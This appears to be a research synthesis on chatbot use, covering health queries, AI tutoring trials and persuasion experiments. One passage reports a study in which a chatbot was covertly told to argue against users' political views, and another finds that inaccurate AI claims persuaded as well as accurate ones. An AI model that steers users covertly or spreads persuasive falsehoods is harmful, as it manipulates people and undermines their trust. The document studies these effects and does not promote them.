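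An outside check, *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), gives a lower figure for learning. It used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and classed 5.85% of the Australian ones as tutoring or teaching. Part of the difference may come from counting conversations instead of messages. A pupil working through an algebra problem might send 20 messages in one conversation, which would raise the share of messages more than the share of conversations. The people in WildChat also seem to differ from ordinary users, since they asked for practical guidance of any kind about half as often as ChatGPT users worldwide.

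A second paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In each country, between 55% and 64% of conversations were personal rather than for work or coursework, and health and wellness was a leading personal topic. Only about 3% of registrations for free online courses came from the least developed countries, so chatbots may be reaching people whom those courses mostly missed.

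ChatGPT use is also shifting toward advice. Writing fell from 34% of requests in July 2024 to 21% in the latest data, and practical advice now leads with 28.1% (Rijo, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, 2026). Work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total (Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026). These figures exclude employer-provided accounts (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026), so some of the fall in work requests may come from people moving their work to a company account.

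When ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, about 200 million of them asked about health each week, and more than 40 million did so daily, according to EMARKETER. If 40 million people ask on an ordinary day, the average person who asks in a given week does so on roughly 1.4 days. That may be enough for someone with a rash or a puzzling test result, but it looks more like people asking when something comes up than using a chatbot to manage an illness from day to day.

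Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports that nearly 2 million messages a week are about health insurance, such as how to compare plans or dispute a bill. Another 580,000 or so a week come from parts of the United States more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital. These figures count messages, so the number of people is smaller.

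### Who asks about health

In a May 2026 survey of 2,480 American adults by KFF, a health research organization, 29% said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024 (KFF, 2026). The other 71% said they used it only occasionally or never. By comparison, 10% of adults in 1947 had used a public library for any purpose in the past month.

Adults under 50 were more likely to use AI this way than older people, and Hispanic adults more likely than White adults. KFF's summary describes use as more common among people with higher incomes or more education, but its detailed results show monthly use at about three in ten across income and education groups. That pattern is much flatter than the one for libraries, which college graduates had used about four times as often as people with only a grade-school education.

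The level of use is uncertain. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), based on a late-February survey, found that 32% had used AI for health in the past year. That is barely more than the share who reported monthly use in May, so either use grew quickly in the spring or people answer such questions imprecisely. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026) reports a Gallup poll from late 2025 in which about a quarter of adults had used AI for health in the past 30 days.

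In the February survey, 65% of users gave quick information or support as a major reason for using AI, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional, and 36% felt more comfortable asking in private. About one in five gave the cost of care as a major reason (32% among users with incomes under $40,000), and slightly fewer said they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to ask AI about mental health (30% versus 14%).

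Some of this use replaces web searches. Karandeep Singh, the chief health AI officer at the University of California San Diego Health, told Swenson and Sanders that AI tools are an upgraded version of the Google searches Americans have run for decades. If most users would otherwise have searched the web, the rise from 17% to 29% overstates how many more people get health information. For people who would have searched anyway, a chatbot's effect depends on how much better its answer is than what they would have found.

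### What takes less effort, and what doesn't

| Step | Library, course or website | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Find the source | Visit, register or search | Open one app for every subject |
| Ask | Use an index, a syllabus or a fixed list of topics | Use ordinary words |
| Get an answer that fits | Work out which parts apply | Describe the case and get a reply about it |
| Follow up | Often nobody to ask | Ask again at any hour |
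| Want to learn | Up to the user | Up to the user |
| Know what to ask | A course or triage form supplies the questions | Mostly up to the user |
| Pay for care, change a habit | Up to the user | Up to the user, with some help on simple tasks |

The first four steps have become much easier. Singh describes a person who once had to comb through 10, 20 or 30 search results and now reads one summary. Someone using NHS 111 online has to pick from about 120 topics, while a ChatGPT user can type that her knee clicks when she climbs the stairs. KFF found that 41% of people who use AI for health have uploaded personal records, such as test results or a doctor's notes, which a leaflet can't explain.

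Tailored advice helps most when readers can't tell which part of the general advice applies to them, for example when reading a page of lab results. It isn't always more useful than general advice, as with the text messages based on local soil tests.

Asking again also helps mainly people who want to understand. Users of the Brazilian hospital app who wanted a different answer had to restart its questions, whereas chatbot users can try for one by rewording a single sentence.

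The desire to learn is as scarce as it was before chatbots. Only about 15% of students who said they intended to finish a free Harvard or MIT course did so, even though the next lecture was easy to find. A chatbot could help a student who was stuck, but would do much less for one who had lost interest.

Knowing what to ask may even be harder with a chatbot. A course syllabus introduces students to things they had never heard of, and a symptom checker asks its own questions. A chatbot can ask questions too, but the user usually chooses the subject. Information changed behavior most where it corrected a mistake, and people seldom ask about mistakes they don't know they are making. Few of the Dominican boys, for example, would have thought to ask a chatbot how much secondary school would raise their earnings.

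A chatbot also doesn't pay for care or shorten the trip to a hospital. A person who asks ChatGPT because she can't afford a doctor, or because the nearest hospital is an hour's drive away, may well learn that she should see a doctor and still face the same obstacle.

Companies are now also trying to make it easier for people to act. Google has said its AI will soon handle tasks such as bookings and purchases inside its search engine, according to Rijo. This could matter more than better answers, since booking links seem to have had more effect than advice in the Portuguese study of Ada. But booking an appointment is a single task, while much of what doctors recommend, such as exercise or a daily pill, has to be repeated.

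### Does conversation persuade people?

Unlike the text in libraries and on websites, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. If a conversation changes people's minds more than a page does, chatbots might also help them accept advice and act on it once they understand it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, with a median length of 14 minutes, in which either an AI or a person tried to persuade them. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

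The AI systems moved ratings by about 14 points more than the neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, even though they chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and could earn bonuses. Coaching based on the AI's replies helped the debaters only slightly, if at all.

In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Some talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, and others had a neutral chat. Compared with the neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude raised it by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

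The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

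These experiments don't show how much conversation adds to text, because no group simply read the arguments. If people are persuaded by a large volume of facts, a long article might have some of the same effect, provided they read it. A conversation may help mostly by keeping them reading. In the experiments, inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when the other side was making things up. A persuasive chatbot can therefore spread mistakes as well as correct them, much as the Austrian doctors who doubted the COVID-19 vaccines passed their doubts on to patients.

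### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Participants in such experiments have agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot much like the commercial ones and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. Participants had four weeks to get used to the chatbot before the eight-week experiment, during which the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

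The researchers randomly chose one group and instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The other participants used the same chatbot without that instruction. At the end, some of them had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, those would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. Given its margin of error, the 1-point shift could easily be zero.

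Much of the difference comes from exposure. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page for everyone. Even then, 40% never saw it. The instruction raised the share of people who met an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. The same division that Angrist and Hull used for the cancer trials therefore gives the effect on users:

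0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

Low exposure roughly halved the effect of the offer, but it doesn't explain why the effect on people who did see the argument was only about a fifth of the 0.36 SD from the open conversation. The most obvious candidate is length. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words in a quiet conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. People who saw more of these mentions were no more persuaded than people who saw fewer.

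Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many people in the other group had last seen an argument weeks before the final survey. In an earlier test, Velez and colleagues paid the same participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favored it. Opinion moved by 0.17 SD, but three weeks later the effect was 0.10 SD. The 21 points would presumably have shrunk too.

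The experiment was about politics, but it suggests a difficulty for well-intentioned uses of chatbots. If a health service wanted a chatbot to mention blood pressure checks whenever the subject fit, openings could be rare, and a passing mention might do little. But people may accept a useful health tip more readily than an argument against their own opinion. Participants who got the hidden arguments rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, and a welcome suggestion might not cause that reaction.

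### From a donation to a habit

A donation is better evidence than an opinion because it costs the giver money. But giving away part of a £1 bonus just after a persuasive chat is about the easiest action a researcher could ask for, since it takes a few seconds and the money is a windfall. Information has changed similar decisions before, such as whether to pick up the cheaper box of headache pills. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which the fact-filled conversations that changed opinions most were less effective at getting people to take political action.

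The researchers contacted their participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to almost nothing. When participants in the charity experiment made a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

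A lasting shift of 1.9 points is impressive for one 14-minute chat, but a habit needs much more. A man prescribed a pill every morning has to keep taking it long after the conversation ends, and he may already agree that he should. If he does, persuasion can't add much, just as medical training added little for military doctors with high blood pressure.

Neither experiment tested repeated open conversations over months with people who wanted to change, which is closer to how patients or students would use a chatbot. They would also need reminders, which chatbots may soon supply. In September, OpenAI announced agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities, so one could presumably ask its user every morning whether they have taken their medication. Reminders seem to have helped the farmers in Kenya and Rwanda, but not for long after the messages stopped.

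## AI tutors: how much students used them and what they learned

Unlike people who ask a chatbot about a rash or an insurance bill, students who get an AI tutor at school often have no reason of their own to use it, because someone else chose the subject and the exercises. But a school can set aside time for the tutor and put a teacher in the room, which a free app or course can't do.

Until recently, there was little good evidence on how well AI tutors work. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys et al., 2026) found only 20 papers that could show an AI tool's causal effect, and none measured effects on students in American schools. By November 2026 the count had risen to 52, and five of the new studies had tested tools for students in American schools (SCALE Initiative, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, 2026). Some of the latest trials also recorded how often students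 used the tutor, which most earlier work left out.

### A tutor one click away

Khanmigo is an AI tutor that Khan Academy launched in 2023. When a student asks for help with an exercise, it replies with hints and questions instead of the answer.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for two years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students who were behind in math already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in those sessions. The other grades continued with their usual small-group teaching, worksheets and, in 14 of the 18 schools, other math software that had no chatbot.

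This arrangement removed most of the usual obstacles. The sessions were compulsory, a teacher supervised them, and the software was free to students. For most of the trial, Khanmigo appeared as an icon on the exercise page, next to prewritten help requests that students could click.

Students in the chosen grades practiced on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week, roughly what its developers recommend. That average even includes students who had improved enough to leave the sessions. In the 99 districts that Khan Academy's own researchers studied, fewer than 5% of students used it that much.

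But few of the students talked to the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 students' messages from the second year to their exercise records.

| Use of Khanmigo in the second year | Share |
|---|---|
| Students who ever sent a message | 96% |
| Practice days on which the median student sent a message | 33% |
| Exercises during which the median student sent a message | 14% |
| Exercises with a mistake during which the median student sent a message | 17% |
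| Messages that contained a math question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |

Students were barely more likely to write to Khanmigo when they had made a mistake than when they hadn't. The largest group of messages, 39%, were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, such as a number with no explanation. These are hard to judge because Khanmigo teaches by asking questions, which invites short replies. Another 24% were clicks on the ready-made requests, and 13% were messages such as "idk" or demands for the answer. About 9% had nothing to do with math.

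Use is probably lower where nobody schedules it. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* reports that around 15% of students with access to Khanmigo engage with it. The report doesn't define engagement, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 96% in Tennessee, where a single message in a year was enough to count.

### Where the Tennessee gain came from

Being in a chosen grade raised math scores by about 0.06 SD per school year, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be due to chance, and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practiced more. The estimate for both years together is only marginally significant. Khan Academy also used the school district's math test to choose each student's exercises, so the program may have prepared students for that test better than for others. State exam results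 were not ready when the paper came out in August.

These figures measure the effect of the offer, averaged over everyone in the chosen grades who had ever entered the remedial program, including those who had since done well enough to leave. In the second year, these students spent about 61% of their terms in the program. Dividing 0.084 SD by 0.61 gives roughly 0.14 SD as the effect of taking part for a full year. This estimate is too high if students who had left still benefited from their earlier practice.

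Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers the larger number. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he rightly points out that most of the comparison schools used rival software, so the trial measured Khan Academy's benefit over the alternatives. But he is wrong that the researchers isolated the students who stayed in the program all year. They rescaled the result for the whole group. They warn against comparing only those who stayed, because the program moves the students it helps most out of the sessions, which makes it look less effective than it is.

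Neither number measures how much the AI contributed. "Taking part" here means attending the sessions, whether or not the student ever wrote to Khanmigo, and the trial had no group that used Khan Academy without it. The best available comparison is an earlier study of Khan Academy without AI, which Oreopoulos also worked on. It estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently. Students in the second year of the Tennessee trial practiced for 10.8 hours on average. At those rates, that much practice would produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD without AI, compared with the actual gain of 0.084 SD.

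The tutor may still have helped a little. The earlier study found that weaker students gained less per hour, and the Tennessee students were all behind, so a result near the top of the range is slightly better than expected. Close supervision could explain that just as well. Among the students who used the program, those who mastered more skills improved more on the test. The number of chats didn't predict improvement once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. This comparison wasn't randomized, and keen students do more of everything.

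The program was still good value. It cost about $15 per student per year, while intensive human tutoring costs several thousand dollars and raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD. A school that already runs remedial sessions gets a small gain for little money, though most of that gain comes from the exercises.

### Scheduled sessions that hardly happened

Students in Tennessee at least did the exercises. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) studied two other American school districts, where many students did not log in. Students in grades one to five were supposed to use an AI reading tutor for at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Its maker says students typically begin to benefit at 30 minutes a week.

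One district ran the sessions in an after-school program and the other during the school day. Among children who worked on their own, 61% in the after-school district and 53% in the school-day district ever used the tutor. Counting those who never logged in, they averaged 2.2 minutes a week in the after-school district and 5.2 in the school-day district. Over a study of about 22 weeks, 2.2 minutes a week adds up to less than an hour.

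In weeks when children used the tutor, they averaged 13 minutes after school and 26 minutes in class, close to the recommended amount. But they used it in only four or five weeks of a program that lasted 14 to 31 weeks. The children who used it tended to be better readers already and were less likely to receive special education, so the tutor mostly didn't reach the children who had the most to gain.

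The researchers wanted to test whether a person could get children to use the tutor more. They randomly assigned some children to small groups led by a helper. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and strong middle school readers in the other. They didn't teach reading. They spent about ten minutes on a check-in, gave the children 15 minutes to use the software, and finished with a short reflection.

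Although this left less time for the software, children with a helper used it more, by one minute a week after school and 4.4 minutes in class. They also read 71% to 80% more stories, which was less than one extra story a week. Use remained well below 30 minutes, and reading scores did not improve. Robinson told Chalkbeat, in *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, that "we never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" whether the tutor works.

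Nobody knows why the children used it so little. They may have found it dull, or the adults may have given them something else to do, which could have been just as useful. Low use by seven-year-olds depends partly on teachers and timetables, since young children rarely decide how to spend a lesson. The Tennessee sessions were already used for remedial math before the trial, and Khan Academy replaced their existing content. The after-school sessions took place during homework time, so homework probably left less time for the reading tutor.

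Schools can therefore make students practice by changing the timetable, but making them ask for help is harder. In Tennessee, weekly practice among students in the program rose from 42 to 48 minutes during the second year, but the number of chats per week stayed the same.

### Help that starts without a request

Several trials avoided this problem by starting the tutoring automatically. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British company with a math practice site, describes a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the site immediately showed some students a prewritten hint and put others in a text chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor read each of LearnLM's messages and could change it before the student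 saw it.

| Help after the mistake | Got the same question right on the second try | Got the first question of the next topic right |
|---|---|---|
| Hint written in advance | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Chat with a human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Chat with LearnLM, checked by a human | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Students tutored by LearnLM did at least as well as those with human tutors. On the next topic they did 5.5 percentage points better, though the margin of error runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Compared with students who got a written hint, they did about 28 points better on the same question and ten points better on the next topic, so roughly a third of the immediate benefit carried over to new problems. Nobody measured whether the benefit lasted for weeks.

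Students in this trial had little choice about starting a chat, but they could still lose interest in it. Only five of LearnLM's 3,617 messages contained a factual error. The human tutors edited about a quarter of the messages, most often because of pace. LearnLM often kept asking students to explain their thinking after they had found the answer and wanted to leave, and tutors cut this short. Without supervision, LearnLM might therefore do worse even if everything it wrote were correct.

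The largest test of an unsupervised tutor also took place in Hamilton County. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built a practice site called NUMI, which more than 6,000 middle school students used for one class period in March 2026. Every student got videos, exercises and worked solutions. Half also got an AI tutor that opened a step-by-step walkthrough after a wrong answer, without the student having to ask.

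Students used this tutor far more than the Tennessee students used Khanmigo. Some also had to follow a mastery rule, which kept them on an exercise until they got three questions in a row right. On the first exercise, these students on average tried about ten questions, went through 2.3 walkthroughs, and twice clicked a button for help getting started. About 42% typed at least one real question or comment about the math.

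Under the mastery rule, students with the AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake than students who saw only a worked solution. They needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer but took almost three minutes longer. Because the lesson had a fixed length, they reached fewer of the later exercises.

A week later the students took a short test without any help. On the question that matched the first exercise, 40.2% of students who had been given the AI answered correctly, compared with 37.0% of those who had not. Chance alone would produce a gap this big about one time in 15. On material they had not practiced, the two groups did equally well, as we would expect if the AI had taught them something specific. The 3.2-point gain is small, but practice had raised scores on that exercise by only 4.3 points among students given neither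 the AI nor the rule.

Suppose that a chat with Khanmigo helped a student after a mistake as much as NUMI's tutor did, by 8.5 percentage points. If students chatted during only 17% of the exercises in which they made a mistake, the average benefit per mistake would be 0.17 × 8.5, or about 1.4 points. A gain that small would be very hard to detect in year-end test scores. This is only a rough illustration of how low use can shrink a helpful tool's average benefit, because the two tools differ in other ways.

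Outside the United States, two programs that set aside time for AI tutoring also did well. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in 11 Ghanaian schools in which two sessions a week with Rori, a math tutor on WhatsApp, raised scores by about 0.36 SD. In Benin City, Nigeria, first-year secondary students practiced English with ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, in a six-week after-school program. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) cites this program as evidence that GPT-4 improves learning when it comes with teacher guidance, structured prompts and material that follows the curriculum.

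The Nigerian trial also measured learning only among students who volunteered. The organizers invited students from nine public schools, and 52% of those eligible expressed interest. If the rest gained nothing, the average effect across everyone invited would be about half as large. The volunteers received ChatGPT, teacher support and extra hours of English together, so the trial can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effects of the other two.

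### When students choose how to use the tutor

Students who use an AI tutor may still learn no more if they use it to avoid the work. The best-known evidence is a trial by Bastani and co-authors, published in 2025, which Oreopoulos and colleagues consider the closest to their own. High school students practiced math with no AI, with open access to GPT-4, or with a version of GPT-4 that gave hints but held back answers. Both AI groups solved more practice problems than the group without AI. On a later exam without AI, students who had used open GPT-4 did worse than those who had practiced without AI, while students who had used the restricted version did no better or worse.

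Practice scores are therefore a misleading measure of an AI tutor, because they rise when students copy as well as when they learn. Copying is also a new kind of loss between access and outcome. Someone who gives up on a free online course learns less than she could have, but a student who copies from a chatbot can end up behind where she would have been without it.

GPT-4 came out in 2023, and current models are far better at math. Their better explanations help students who read them, but their more reliable answers also make copying more rewarding, so there is no reason to expect the problem to fade as models improve. Later findings are mostly similar. Lehmann and co-authors found that students in programming classes who asked AI for explanations tended to learn more, while those who asked for solutions did not. This was a correlation, and the students who asked for explanations were probably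 more motivated to begin with. Fesler and colleagues concluded from their review that AI reliably improves students' work while they have it, that results are mixed once it is gone, and that tools designed to hold back answers look more promising than general chatbots.

The mastery rule in NUMI was meant to make copying pointless, since a student who copied one answer still had to solve the next question. On its own, the rule raised the share of students who got three in a row by 29 percentage points, but those students did no better than others on the test a week later. Some may have reached three in a row by luck or by getting used to one type of question. The AI had no visible effect on the later test for students without the rule. The estimates are too imprecise to prove that the rule and the AI work only in combination, but they are consistent with the idea that students need both a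 reason to understand their mistakes and an explanation of them.

Fischer and colleagues paid 334 university students in a Berlin laboratory to study an economics text for 25 minutes and then take a test without notes or AI. One group had only the text, a second also had a GPT-4 tutor from the start, and a third got the tutor after ten minutes of reading. Compared with the text-only group, students who had the tutor from the start scored 0.34 SD higher, and those who got it later scored 0.13 SD higher, though the smaller difference could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that the third group would do best because it had to read before asking for answers, but they didn't find answer-seeking to be a problem.

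The setting explains a lot of this. The students had a text to understand and no exercises, so the tutor could not simply give them the answers. They earned 25 cents for each correct answer, knew that the test was minutes away, and could not open any other website. The researchers excluded two students who kept the text or the tutor open during the test. The tutor also helped mainly students who started with less knowledge and those who said they were not prone to procrastinate or get distracted. A remedial math class probably has many students who start with less knowledge, but fewer who are not prone to procrastination or distraction.

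In university courses, a tutor has more room to replace students' own work. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, ran a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, giving some students access to an AI tutor built into their course. Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Access also reduced participation on the course website by 0.90 SD. The grade losses seemed larger for students who were the first in their family to go to college.

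An effect that large from merely offering the tutor is surprising, and it may shrink in later trials. Across all the courses in the trial, grades fell by 0.29 SD, which was only marginally significant. With 30 instructors, a few unusual sections could change the result substantially. Website activity may have dropped partly because students took their questions to the tutor instead of a discussion board, but that would not explain the lower grades. If the effect is real, the most likely reason is the one the researchers suggest, that the tutor drew students away from activities that had been teaching them.

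AI tutors may not harm younger students in supervised classes. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that a second study, of a different tutor, found tentative evidence that a little AI math practice might help struggling middle schoolers. In a course that already works, however, an AI tutor can leave students worse off than having no tutor. Forecasters often overlook this possibility and treat no effect as the worst case, since people can always ignore a free tool.

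### The offer and the users in a Belgian trial

In a Belgian trial, an AI tutor's results looked different depending on which students the researchers counted. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, randomly assigned 2,440 secondary school students to learn about income tax with ordinary course materials, a general chatbot, or a tailored chatbot. The general chatbot had no specific information about Belgian tax law. The tailored one was built around the Belgian tax code and the Flemish curriculum, and it adjusted to each student's answers.

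Only about a quarter of the students finished the module and took the test that followed. The tailored chatbot raised the completion rate by 9.7 percentage points compared with the ordinary materials, and the general chatbot lowered it by 5.0 points. Among students who used the general chatbot, those who finished had started with clearly higher test scores than those who gave up. This difference was smaller among students who used the tailored chatbot. A chatbot that doesn't fit the course may therefore discourage weaker students in particular.

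Being offered the tailored chatbot raised scores on the immediate test by 0.036 SD, averaged over all students. The paper also reports a gain ten times as large, 0.36 SD, but this is for students who completed the module because of the chatbot, and on a different test of what they remembered two months later. The effect of the offer on that later test was about zero, with a very large margin of error.

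The 0.036 is the more reliable number, but it counts every student who left as having learned nothing, so a group with more finishers almost automatically gets a higher average. If we treat it as a real effect and divide it by the 9.7 percentage points of extra completion, as Angrist and Hull did for the cancer trials, we get about 0.37 SD for the extra finishers on the immediate test. The paper reports only 0.06 SD for the effect of completion on that test.

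The two numbers differ because the paper calculates its effect on users only from students who took the tests. Among them, nearly everyone assigned to a chatbot had completed the module with it, so random assignment no longer corrects for who dropped out. The result in effect compares finishers from different groups, and the finishers differ between groups. For the two-month test, it uses only 141 of the 2,440 students. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte warn that a simple comparison of finishers gives nearly 0.4 SD on that test, while their more credible estimates are close to zero. The 0.36 SD is almost the same as the figure they warn about, so a forecaster should not rely on it.

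The finding about completion is more reliable, because the researchers could see who finished in every group. It suggests that design can change how many students use a tutor properly, at least when the alternative is a worksheet. But well over half of the students with the better chatbot finished no modules.

### Khan Academy's redesign

Khan Academy responded to low use by no longer waiting for students to ask for help. Khanmigo's first version assumed that students would notice they needed help, open a separate chat and put their confusion into words. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan concedes that this version didn't change learning as much as many had hoped. He says Khanmigo now prompts students to explain how they arrived at an answer, though they can still decline.

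According to Khan Academy's *Built in the Open*, the company decided in January 2025 to rebuild its site and tried the new version in the 2025–26 school year with about 5,100 students in five districts. Khanmigo now appears inside the exercise when a student is stuck or has made a mistake. Khan Academy has also loosened its rule against giving answers. Khanmigo still offers only gentle hints before a student submits an answer, but it can walk through the solution after a wrong one, much as NUMI's tutor did. Students see a list of assignments with due dates, which partly provides the deadlines that free courses lacked, and they earn points and confetti for finishing them. Khan Academy planned to give all its district partners the new version starting in the summer of 2026.

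Teachers and students in the pilot praised Khanmigo, but Khan Academy has published no test scores from these districts. Its best evidence comes from product tests that randomly assigned users to different versions of Khanmigo. Khan Academy ran about 20 of these tests between October 2025 and April 2026, covering more than 15 million conversations. The main measure of learning was whether students who had just received help solved the next problem on the same skill on their own.

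Telling Khanmigo which problems a student had recently got right and wrong improved that measure by 3.4%. Offering a quick review of earlier skills the student had missed improved it by 2.7%. Khan Academy puts the total gain from its changes at six percentage points. Other ideas, such as giving Khanmigo examples of different types of problem, made no difference.

These improvements are real, and the tests were large enough to detect them. But the tests measured the quality of conversations students had already started, and the improvements add little for students who never start one. Solving the next problem is also weak evidence of lasting knowledge. Students under NUMI's mastery rule reached three correct answers in a row far more often than other students but remembered no more a week later.

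The Tennessee trial provides one small test of whether prompting students is enough to get them to use an AI tutor. On January 29, 2026, in the middle of the second year, Khan Academy changed the site so that Khanmigo opened automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no effect on the share of exercises in which students sent a message, on messages after mistakes, or on the length of conversations. The full redesign does much more than open a chat window, since it responds to what the student has just done. Still, the result suggests that students can ignore a tutor that is already open as easily as one they have to open themselves. NUMI's students did engage, but their lesson was built around the tutor, researchers were watching, and the study lasted only one class period, which left little time for them to lose interest.

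Newer AI models may help in ways that these trials could not test. In August 2026 Khan Academy added diagrams, built with Google's Gemini models, that students can move around while Khanmigo responds. Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice* reports only preliminary signs that students engage more and do better on the next problem. None of the trials described here used a model released since the summer of 2026, and the SCALE Initiative's November review includes no papers published after June. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is already good enough for a keen student who wants a tutor, but that most students don't use it that way. A more capable model would help keen students most, unless its voice, its memory of past lessons or its ability to see a student's work also makes other students want to talk to it.

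A trial could answer that question, but Khan Academy's rollout makes it harder. Every district partner gets the redesign in the same school year, so none will be left on the old version for comparison. If scores rise in spring 2027, the company won't be able to tell from its own districts how much of the rise came from Khanmigo and how much from the due dates, rewards and extra practice. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign students to the new site with or without the AI, as the NUMI team did, and follow them for a year instead of a week.

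## AI medical and personal advice: from correct answer to action

People who ask a chatbot about a rash or a quarrel with a sister chose the subject themselves, so getting them to use the tool is less of a problem than it was with school tutors. The losses come later, when the user has to get the model's information in a form she can use, act on it, and benefit from acting.

### Right answers that users didn't give

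Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in Britain to act as patients. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

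The models did well when researchers gave them the full text of a scenario, but much worse when a person acted as the intermediary.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right level of care about as often as people with one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If about a third of the model users named one, then a little under half of the others did.

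In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. They therefore missed roughly a quarter of the relevant conditions they could have identified, because they didn't get the whole story or misread it. In about half of the remaining cases, the model mentioned the condition but the user left it out of the final answer.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out important facts, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers. The models made mistakes too. Two users described the same kind of brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

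Users were also poor at choosing among the model's suggestions. A typical conversation produced about two possible conditions, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions users named, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than picking a suggestion at random. Yet 69% of Americans who use AI for health at least monthly are confident they can tell whether health information from AI is true, according to KFF.

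Better communication would have helped less with choosing the level of care, because the models alone got that right only 56% of the time. If every participant had copied the model's answer, accuracy would have risen from about 43% to 56%. Doing well on that step would have taken both more accurate models and better communication.

The participants acted out an illness from a page of facts, while a real patient has to work out which of her sensations matter, but she also has a stronger reason to get the answer right. It is hard to say which difference matters more, but medical ignorance can't be the only cause of the gap. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with an AI model did only slightly better on diagnostic problems than physicians without one, and both did worse than the model on its own.

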